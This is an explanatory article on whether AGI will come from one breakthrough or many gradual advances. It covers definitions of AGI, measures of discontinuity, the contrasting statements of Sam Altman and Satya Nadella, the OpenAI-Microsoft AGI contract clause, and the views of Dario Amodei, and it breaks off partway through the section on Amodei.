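# Will AGI Come from One Breakthrough or Many Gradual Advances? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Views of AI Lab Leaders

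## What would count as a single breakthrough, and what as gradual progress?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several large companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about how it will happen. Some expect one decisive discovery, others expect a series of medium-sized ones, and others think steady improvements to today's methods will be enough. In February 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that AGI needed many medium-sized breakthroughs but no big one, while Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, said that AGI was nowhere close. Both could be right, because Altman was talking about how many ideas are missing and Nadella about how far there is to go.

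In this debate, a breakthrough is a new idea that removes an obstacle that more effort with existing methods would not have removed. Gradual progress comes from many small advances and more resources, none of them decisive alone. Applying these definitions to AI requires some knowledge of how engineers build current systems.

### How a language model is made

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on large language models. Each model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that are loosely inspired by brain cells and joined by connections of different strengths. Engineers give the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts these strengths (the model's weights, or parameters) to reduce errors in the output, so no one sets them by hand. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed".

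Most leading models use the transformer, a design that researchers published in 2017. Its main feature is attention, a mechanism that picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the word the model is processing. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", attention lets the model connect "it" with "ball" rather than "dog". It can also connect words that are many pages apart.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model works through up to trillions of examples, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers refine the base model by showing it good answers to imitate and by using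 reinforcement learning, in which an automatic signal rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The signal can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning of this kind produced the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

All of this uses compute, the calculation that goes into training or running a model. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. AI researchers use the term "scaling" for this strategy of keeping broadly the same method but adding compute, data and parameters.

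The transformer looks like a breakthrough, while the 10,000-fold growth in compute looks incremental. Reasoning models are harder to classify. Pachocki dates the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale their training to mid-2023, and he remembers spending that night at the office thinking about what they meant, which suggests a breakthrough. Yet he regards new algorithms "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. Nobody tested how far the older models would have got with the same money and no new idea, which is what we would need to know to settle the matter, so people who agree on the dates and numbers can still count the breakthroughs differently.

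### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this covers only "most" work, a system could meet the definition and still be very bad at things any employee finds easy.

Other definitions set the bar higher or lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its overview *AGI* that AGI has to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI. The lowest, "Emerging AGI", requires only that a system match unskilled people, and ChatGPT had already reached it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, is a safety plan for a much higher level, where a system matches the 99th percentile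 of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Other tests use economic results instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy.

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is the time businesses would need to put the machines to work, but its size also suggests that many respondents had no clear idea of what they were forecasting.

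The definition of AGI also affects how many ideas seem to be missing. Under the charter's definition, AGI could have a few permanent weaknesses, since a system with gaps might still do most paid work. People who require AGI to match humans at everything, including learning a job over months as a new employee does, are more likely to conclude that it needs a breakthrough, because without one, present methods would have to close every gap.

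### Four questions that people run together

When someone calls the path to AGI "gradual", it is worth asking what exactly is supposed to be gradual. There are four separate questions in play:

- Does AGI need one new idea, or many, or none?
- Does measured ability climb smoothly, or does it jump?
- Is the change fast or slow by the calendar?
- How far away is AGI?

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. For example, a thousand improvements to the efficiency of AI training, each worth 1%, would together multiply efficiency by about 21,000. The process would be incremental, since no single improvement would be decisive. The world would have time to adjust if human researchers found them over fifty years, but not if automated researchers found them in two, even though the ideas would be the same and each step just as small.

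Shah and colleagues build their safety plan on this distinction. They assume that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. They explicitly make no assumption about how fast this will happen in calendar time, because AI that does AI research could make research effort grow very quickly. Progress might then look nearly vertical when plotted against years but gradual when plotted against research effort.

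One large idea can also take effect slowly. Factories had to change before electric power made them more productive, and Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. They add that software spreads faster than motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be much shorter. They advise separating three dates: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

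The number of ideas needed has some bearing on how smooth progress is. Shah and colleagues argue that when thousands of researchers work on a problem, the work splits into many streams, and a leap in one rarely moves the total by much. If the streams depend on one another, the slower ones hold the total back. If they can substitute for one another, the total is a sum of many contributions, and the surprises partly cancel out. This is a reason to expect smooth progress from many ideas, but they could still produce a jump if the system works only once the last one is in place. A single new idea can arrive without a jump if its first version is weak and its advantage shows only after years of scaling.

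People expect AGI soon by either route. According to METR, some believe a few more years of scaling will be enough, while others think fundamentally new approaches are necessary. Someone who thinks new approaches are necessary can still expect AGI soon, since a missing idea can be found at any time. Within days of the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing talk of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine", Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Someone who believes in steady progress can also expect a long wait, because AGI may be far enough away that steady progress takes a lifetime to reach it.

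### How to measure a jump

Words like "sudden" are too loose to test against evidence, so the research group AI Impacts worked out a measure. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend predicted. Its size comes in years, namely the years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain:

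*size in years = (new value − value the trend predicted for that date) ÷ the trend's gain per year*

If the best AI score on a test has been rising by 5 points a year and a new system scores 40 points above that trend, the jump equals eight years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with a larger jump. A measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190, or 95 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. By that standard, neither the eight-year jump in the test score nor the jump of just over five years that AI Impacts found in computer chess in 2007 is substantial.

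Many AI trends grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so that factor must be used to calculate how many years ahead of trend an advance is. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a training run 25 times above trend would be two years ahead (5 × 5 = 25). To be ten years ahead, it would have to exceed the trend by a factor of nearly ten million. The faster a field moves, the larger a change has to be to count as a discontinuity, so a fast field can go through upheaval even if this measure finds no discontinuity.

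The result also depends on the choice of metric and on the researcher's judgment. A new cotton gin might greatly increase the cotton cleaned per worker but barely change the price of cotton. When data are sparse or noisy, there may be no trend to depart from, so AI Impacts has a researcher judge each case and reserves the word "robust" for clear breaks with an established trend. A burst of progress after a long stall does not count if it only catches up with the old trend. First appearances do not count either. The number of AGI systems will one day go from zero to one, which is an infinite increase by this calculation, even if the last step before it was tiny.

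An advance can also speed up progress without causing a sudden jump. Whether or not the idea behind reasoning models counts as a breakthrough, they had this effect on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI capability into a single score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. After one year at the faster rate, the best score is 8 points higher than it would have been at the slower rate. That gain equals about 1.3 years of progress at the slower rate, and it builds up over several models.

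### Why the answer matters

If AI abilities improve in small steps, a weak version of a dangerous skill appears before the strong version, and anyone who tests for it can find it. A large jump removes that warning. Even with smooth progress, people would have hardly any time to act on the warning if a decade's worth of change happened in six months.

It also matters for whether one company or country could pull away from the rest. AI Impacts suggests that a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead too great for rivals to contest, arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere. Arithmetic only partly supports this, because a lead can also widen when everyone speeds up. At 14 index points a year, a developer six months ahead of its rivals leads by 7 points. If everyone's pace rose tenfold, the same six months would mean a lead of 70 points, with no jump at any stage. How long a lead lasts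 also depends on copying. Developers can use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps followers catch up but does not by itself put anyone in front.

In practice, the two views differ most sharply over safety. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, it made sense to practice by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to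 make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the race to build superhuman AI, argues that this confuses continuous progress with slow progress. In AI forecasting, "continuous" means consistent with the past trend, so continuous progress can still be fast. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. Being able to predict a change that large would not make it manageable. This is a good objection to anyone who finds smooth progress reassuring in itself.

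This argument has less force against Shah and colleagues, who don't assume that progress will be slow. They need only enough continuity for tests on today's models to reveal the flaws in safety methods before much stronger models arrive. They can tolerate some surprises, provided that these are rare, each stays within a narrow skill, and no single step takes a model from useless to reliable at a task. If progress takes less calendar time, they expect AI to take over more of the safety work so that testing keeps pace. The MIRI writer objects to OpenAI's version of this idea, arguing that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that will reliably try to solve the safety problem, so the plan relies on what it is supposed to deliver.

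## What have Sam Altman and Satya Nadella said, and why do they differ?

Altman and Nadella made their remarks about AGI in the same Forbes profile of Altman, which Forbes India also carried. They are business partners. Nadella testified in court in May 2026 that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when other investors passed, and Quartz (2026) puts Microsoft's investments in OpenAI since 2019 at more than $13 billion. Seven years into the partnership, the two men disagreed about whether AGI was nearly built.

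"We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," Altman told Forbes. A few days later he took this back, saying he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of an item from The Verge. He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", but "I don't think we need a big one." In Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants*, Nadella said he did not think anyone was "anywhere close" to AGI. He called getting there a technical process and said it was "not about Sam or me declaring it". He had a practical reason to mention declarations, because the contract between the two companies gave legal force to an official declaration of AGI.

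On this view several ideas are still missing, but none is decisive by itself. He is therefore between people who are waiting for one decisive discovery and people who think more chips will be enough. Stories of sudden breakthroughs and of gradual progress both seem to appeal to him. He keeps a rod of depleted uranium in his office, and he told Forbes how one discovery in physics led to an atomic bomb a couple of decades later. In the same conversation he marvelled at how each generation "builds a new layer of scaffolding".

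### How Altman's account has moved

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. Two weeks later, rumours spread on X that the company had already built it. Altman replied that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) had started. He also wrote that the insights behind OpenAI's existing models would carry the field a long way, which implies that researchers had already found the hard ideas.

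When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as a set of incremental improvements where many had expected a breakthrough, and remarked on how far Altman had backed away from talk of AGI. By the end of the year, he was suggesting that the AGI milestone had already passed. Windows Central quotes him as saying that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. He proposed moving on to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that is better than any person, even one helped by AI, at being president of the United States, running a major company or leading a very large laboratory.

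Altman's February 2026 remark about medium-sized breakthroughs was a step back from his January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, since it implied that the company still had a lot to find out. He still said in New Delhi later that month that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that progress inside the leading labs was faster than he had anticipated, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

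In March 2026 Altman bet that there was "another new architecture to find", as large an improvement as the transformer had been over LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time. That sounds like the opposite of "I don't think we need a big one". He said he would use AI to help look for such a "mega breakthrough". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued since 2022 that scaling alone would not lead to AGI, took this as an admission. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he contrasted the remark with Altman's confidence fourteen months earlier.

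But the sentence that Marcus quotes does not mention AGI. A commenter under the post, who had watched the whole interview, said that Altman was actually asked which part of AI today resembles OpenAI in 2016, undervalued but able to take off. The commenter also said that Altman had told the audience earlier that students then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. If that is right, Altman expected AGI within about two years whether or not anyone found the new architecture he believed was possible.

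Marcus is still partly right, because Altman's bet implies that today's design is far from the best one possible. The bet also makes the argument harder to settle later. If somebody finds an idea as important as the transformer in 2027 and AGI follows in 2028, people will credit the idea, even if the older methods would have reached AGI a year later.

Altman's line "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough" also circulates, but he was talking about energy when he said it at Davos in January 2024. He said AI would need far more electricity than people expected, and he wanted cheaper solar power or nuclear fusion to supply it. The quotation isn't about how many ideas AI research is missing.

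Altman's language grew stronger again over the summer of 2026. In July he spoke of being "in the singularity", the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast to foresee. In August TIME published long interviews with OpenAI's leaders in Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). According to Infobae's Spanish summary, *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. He linked this to Astra, a new family of models. TIME's reporter watched sixteen Astra agents divide a research-level mathematics problem among themselves, solve the parts and assemble a possible proof. Altman hoped Astra would be the first OpenAI model to invent new things in a way that mattered, an ability he considers especially close to what he means by AGI.

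The February and August statements are hard to reconcile. If AGI needed many medium-sized breakthroughs in February and OpenAI was going to have it by December, several had to come every few months. That pace is possible in a year like 2026. Altman may instead have had a different definition of AGI in mind, since "invents new things" is not the test in OpenAI's charter.

### What does it mean to be 80% of the way there?

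Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, told TIME that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae points out that this is an internal estimate and that nobody has a scale for measuring it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given a similar figure in the spring, when Alex Kantrowitz asked him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI had already arrived. Brockman said he was "70-80% there" and called the question more of a vibe than a science.

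These figures are two people's impressions, so they do not show that OpenAI moved from 75% to 80% between spring and August. They also don't show what the remaining 20% consists of. Brockman said that AI was already superhuman at many tasks, including writing code, but still struggled with some very basic ones that any person can do. More of the same work will fix those weaknesses if they are unrelated, but if they share a cause, such as an inability to learn from experience, the remaining 20% could require one new idea and take a long time.

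Brockman does not expect to need one. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go, and that they would reach AGI. OpenAI acted on this belief by closing its video generator, Sora, which it had built with a different method, and moving the computing power to its GPT models. Giving up a product is better evidence of what the company believes than a slogan, though it is not evidence that the belief is true. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

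Brockman also said that in December 2025 new models went from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. For years he had tested models by asking them to build a website that had once taken him months. During 2025 the job took about four hours and several rounds of instructions, and in December a model did it in one attempt. Asked what had caused the leap, he mentioned better base models but said it was "not any one thing". He called such changes leaps in some ways and continuous in others, since the models had started at 20% and not at zero.

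By September OpenAI's tone had changed. According to M.G. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the world was now in the AGI era. Asked whether this was a formal announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had used the word "spiritual" in February to withdraw a claim, whereas Brockman was making one. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

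### What Nadella has said

Altman once called Nadella an "AGI believer", according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in The Algorithmage's *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025). That is partly why some people at OpenAI were surprised in February 2025, when Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to declare that they had reached an AGI milestone. He proposed another test, which The Decoder reports as 10% annual growth in the world economy.

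This is a severe standard. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while at 10% it doubles in a little over seven. Some countries have grown that fast for long periods while catching up with richer ones, but the world as a whole never has. No laboratory can pass this test by training a system for it, but the test would show the change late. If offices are as slow to reorganise around AI as factories were around electric motors, a system could do most jobs better than people for years while growth hardly changed.

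Nadella keeps returning to that gap between what models can do and what people get out of them. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he politely doubted the labs' projections of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028. On December 29 he published an essay saying that AI had passed its initial phase of discovery and that its capabilities were now outpacing people's ability to use them. GamesRadar covered the essay with some mockery in *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI*. Skye Jacobs, in *Satya Nadella starts blogging about AI*, quotes his forecast that the industry would move "from models to systems", combining several models and agents, giving them memory, controlling what they may access and letting them use tools safely.

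Nadella still seems to expect AI to improve with more compute. Marcus lists him among the executives who have hinted at doubts about scaling, but in 2026 Nadella said more than once that "intelligence is log of compute", a rough rule that he told one interviewer "kind of works", according to a transcript published by Xskill. The rule means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has been doing, models improve by the same amount every year, roughly 70% of the gain from a tenfold increase. Under this rule, progress is gradual and doesn't depend on a breakthrough. But the bill rises fivefold with each yearly step, which may explain why Nadella, whose company pays such bills, keeps asking what customers do with the results.

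In June 2026 the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork interviewed Nadella on stage (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy*). He still gave 10% economic growth as his benchmark for AGI, but added that growth will follow only when the value of the last token (the unit of text in which companies sell AI) matches its cost. If firms boast about their models while the economy grows at 2%, he warned, "this is not going to end well".

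In November 2026 Nadella seemed to change his mind about AGI. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which reproduces The Verge's account, quotes him as saying he was "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming, "at an economy level". He asked how a political economy would organise itself around AGI. He worried that a single model could become a monopoly, since it could become a healthcare company, a financial firm or even the government. He also doubted that anyone could win an election in a country with "only capital and there's no labor".

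Those remarks concern what AGI would do to firms, wages and democracy. Nadella gave no date and did not say that AGI had come closer, so he did not revise the "not anywhere close" he gave Forbes in February. The remarks do show that he thinks AGI is worth planning for. The same week, he admitted that he had changed his mind about AI and software engineering. Marty Spargo reports in *Satya Nadella admits Microsoft underestimated AI before changing its engineering strategy* that Nadella said Microsoft had at first doubted whether AI could write software at all. Later he wondered whether the company would still need software engineers, and he concluded that it would, but that their jobs would change. Microsoft says that nine engineers on one of its products merged 1,211 sets of code changes on October 21.

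### Do they mean different things by AGI?

Altman and Nadella disagree largely because Altman judges AGI by what a system can do, while Nadella judges it by what has happened to the economy. A model that met Altman's standard in 2026 might not meet Nadella's until the 2030s, so "very close" and "not anywhere close" could both describe the same model.

OpenAI and Microsoft had, however, signed the same definition of AGI. Their 2019 agreement, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman, defines AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Altman was therefore wrong when he complained in late 2025 that "we never defined that". But the companies had never agreed on how to check whether a system met the definition. Altman takes "outperforms humans at most economically valuable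 work" to mean winning against experts on a set of sample tasks, while Nadella takes it to mean that employers, given the choice, hand over most of the work.

Nadella thinks AGI needs further technical work as well as wider adoption. He told Forbes that reaching AGI was a technical process, and the systems he described in December still needed memory, access controls and safe use of tools. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had to work out how a model gets its context, how companies give it credentials and how they audit what it has done. He also shares Nadella's view that people use only part of what the models can already do, and thinks a massive economic shift would follow even without further progress. The two companies therefore describe much of the same unfinished work, but OpenAI thinks it is nearly done.

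### Have they seen different evidence?

Altman sees models months before the public does, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft makes it less likely that he knows something Nadella does not. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, it held rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and these explicitly covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The rights do not prove that Nadella saw those models demonstrated, but Microsoft was better placed than any other outsider to find out what OpenAI had.

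It is more plausible that they weigh the same facts differently. OpenAI is a company of software engineers, as Brockman admitted when explaining why it had taken so long to see uses for its coding agent outside programming. AI has also improved fastest at coding because, as he said in the same interview, developers can train a model very effectively on tasks with a checkable answer. Testing whether a program works is much easier than scoring a poem. People who watch AI write software all day will tend to overestimate how far it has come at everything else. In 2025, according to The Algorithmage, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer, which would have treated one profession as representative of most of the economy.

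Nadella's evidence comes from customers. In the interview that Xskill published, he said the "true eval" is when people can do unique things whose value they alone can judge, and he thought the industry had underestimated how complicated real deployment would be. This evidence is also biased, because a hospital that has not changed its procedures will report that AI does little for it, whatever the model could do. Nadella's opinion shifted most on software, where Microsoft could watch its own engineers, which suggests that he does change his mind when he trusts the evidence.

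### The clause that put a price on AGI

Until 2026 the two companies also stood to gain or lose money depending on the answer. When Microsoft first invested, in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies. Fortune (2024) explains that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and any AGI would then be excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. This clause was meant to keep a technology that might transform the world from ending up with one profit-seeking company. The Decoder reports that people laughed at the clause at the time.

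They stopped laughing as the models improved. When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, it obtained a second threshold, called "sufficient AGI". Its exclusive rights would end only when OpenAI's systems were capable of earning the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays a report by The Information, noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. But because the threshold concerned what the systems could earn, a board could in principle decide it had been met before any of the money came in.

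By June 2025 the clause had become the main sticking point in negotiations over OpenAI's corporate structure. Futurism, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future products. To declare AGI, the board only had to act in good faith, though Microsoft could have sued and kept the matter in court for years. Fortune (2025) describes the power to declare AGI as possible leverage for OpenAI and reports that Microsoft feared a premature announcement. Nadella's complaint about companies that award themselves milestones dates from these months, and it would have been a useful negotiating position for Microsoft whether or not he believed it.

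The agreement of October 28, 2025 removed most of the danger. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, and gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. A panel verdict that AGI had been reached would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive position. If the verdict came before 2030, it would also end Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. On February 27, 2026, a few weeks after the Forbes profile, the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the procedure for verifying it were unchanged.

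Two months later they dropped the trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a fixed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20%. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in force, and Brockman's answer to reporters in September confirmed this.

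### Did their views change when the money did?

OpenAI's public claims about AGI grew bolder as it lost the power to declare AGI, the opposite of what we would expect if the clause had been driving what Altman and Nadella said. In January 2025, when OpenAI alone could declare AGI and a declaration would have been most valuable, Altman wrote that the company had not built it, and that August he was avoiding the word. He began to say that AGI had "whooshed by" around the time the decision passed from OpenAI to the expert panel. The strongest statements, his end-of-year forecast and Brockman's "AGI era", came after the trigger was removed in April 2026.

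One explanation is that, while the clause was in force, a literal claim of AGI from Altman could have started a legal fight. That would explain his quick retreat to "spiritual" in February. Once the term had no legal consequences, OpenAI could use it freely. But the company may also have had financial reasons to sound optimistic. Forbes reported that it was seeking another $100 billion at a valuation of $830 billion, and remarked that Altman's predictions need to come true to justify such figures. By June, Nadella was saying that OpenAI had filed to go public. Altman therefore still had an interest in sounding optimistic after the clause ended, and we cannot tell from the timing how much of his confidence is sincere.

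The influence of incentives is easier to test in Nadella's case. He proposed the 10% benchmark when an early declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars, and he gave the same benchmark in June 2026, when a declaration would have cost it nothing. The benchmark was therefore probably not just a bargaining device. His warmer language in November fits the change in incentives, but it fits the arrival of better coding agents equally well. A new estimate of how far away AGI is would help, now that Microsoft has no money at stake, but he has not given one.

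Nadella has commercial interests too. Microsoft sells tools that companies use to put AI to work, so it benefits if customers believe that value comes from deploying AI rather than owning the best model. It also held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion, so it gains if investors share Altman's optimism.

Altman and Nadella both have a financial interest in AGI coming from gradual advances. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Data centres on that scale make sense if present methods keep improving with more computing power. They would be a much worse investment if AGI depended on a single missing idea, which might arrive late or come from a rival with less hardware. Altman says that no big breakthrough is needed, and Nadella says that intelligence grows with the logarithm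 of compute. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people who had not already committed money to data centres.

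## What do the heads of other AI labs expect, and do researchers agree?

Neither Altman nor Nadella is waiting for one big discovery, but their agreement means little because their companies are tied together. The heads of other labs have different views. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks today's methods may be enough to reach AGI. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind believes several major advances are still missing, yet he expects AGI at about the same time as Amodei does.

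### Dario Amodei: present methods may be enough

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a data center". He means many copies of a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually, uses a computer the way office workers do and can act on the physical world. This is a higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, since most paid work doesn't require that level of intellect.

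Amodei explained why he thinks this is close in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. By "the end" he means the point where models reach that level, not a stall. His reasoning goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. In it he argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale. His list also included two items about keeping the numbers inside the network stable. He told Patel he had seen very little since then that contradicted the hypothesis.

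The main evidence used to come from scaling laws for pretraining, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Amodei says that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of the amount of training, similar to Nadella's rule about compute. He thinks models have gone from the level of a smart high-school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, within a year or two of when he expected. He told Patel that he expects steep but "smooth exponentials".

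Amodei also disputes the view that reinforcement learning only teaches narrow tricks. OpenAI trained its first GPT model largely on fiction, and it did not generalise well to other kinds of text. The second, trained on a broad sample of the web, did much better. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

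Patel raised an objection that he associated with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. If models had the core of human learning, they would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use Excel, so the labs may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models read trillions of words and people do not, but guessed that this "probably doesn't matter". He thinks pretraining does part of what evolution did for the human brain, which starts life with much of its structure in place, while a model starts from random numbers.

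Patel also complained that language models do not improve with experience as people do. He has tried for years to give them simple text jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. They do "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he still hires people because they improve over six months. He suspected that coding had advanced so fast because the code itself contains most of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei replied that in coding, a model learns in one reading what takes an engineer months. Models can take in about a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He thinks this ability, combined with broad training, "may just be enough", though he allows that there may be gaps.

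The largest gap is continual learning, which means learning from experience after training has ended and retaining what is learned, as an employee does. Amodei sees a good chance that Anthropic or another lab will solve it within a year or two, perhaps just by letting models take in more text at once, which he regards as an engineering problem. Patel pointed out that the amount of text models can take in rose from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since, and that users find models get worse on very long texts. Hassabis also lists continual learning as missing, but he calls it a major advance, so much of his disagreement with Amodei is about what to call the same unsolved problem.

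### How sure is Amodei about the date?

Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt came from possible outside shocks, such as a war over Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the other half from tasks whose results are hard to check, like writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Later in the conversation he raised the 90% to 95% or 99%. He also gave a shorter forecast of one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". Newspapers tend to quote only this one.

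Amodei's spending fits those odds. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Patel asked why Amodei was not buying all the computing power he could if he expected a country of geniuses. Amodei answered that companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, and the same could happen if AI that capable arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. He was also unsure how soon customers would pay for it, and thought the delay could be one to five years.

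Amodei's dates have moved very little. At Davos in January 2025 he said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A year later he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* gives the essay's forecast as possibly two years. By June 2026 he had made his forecast conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028.

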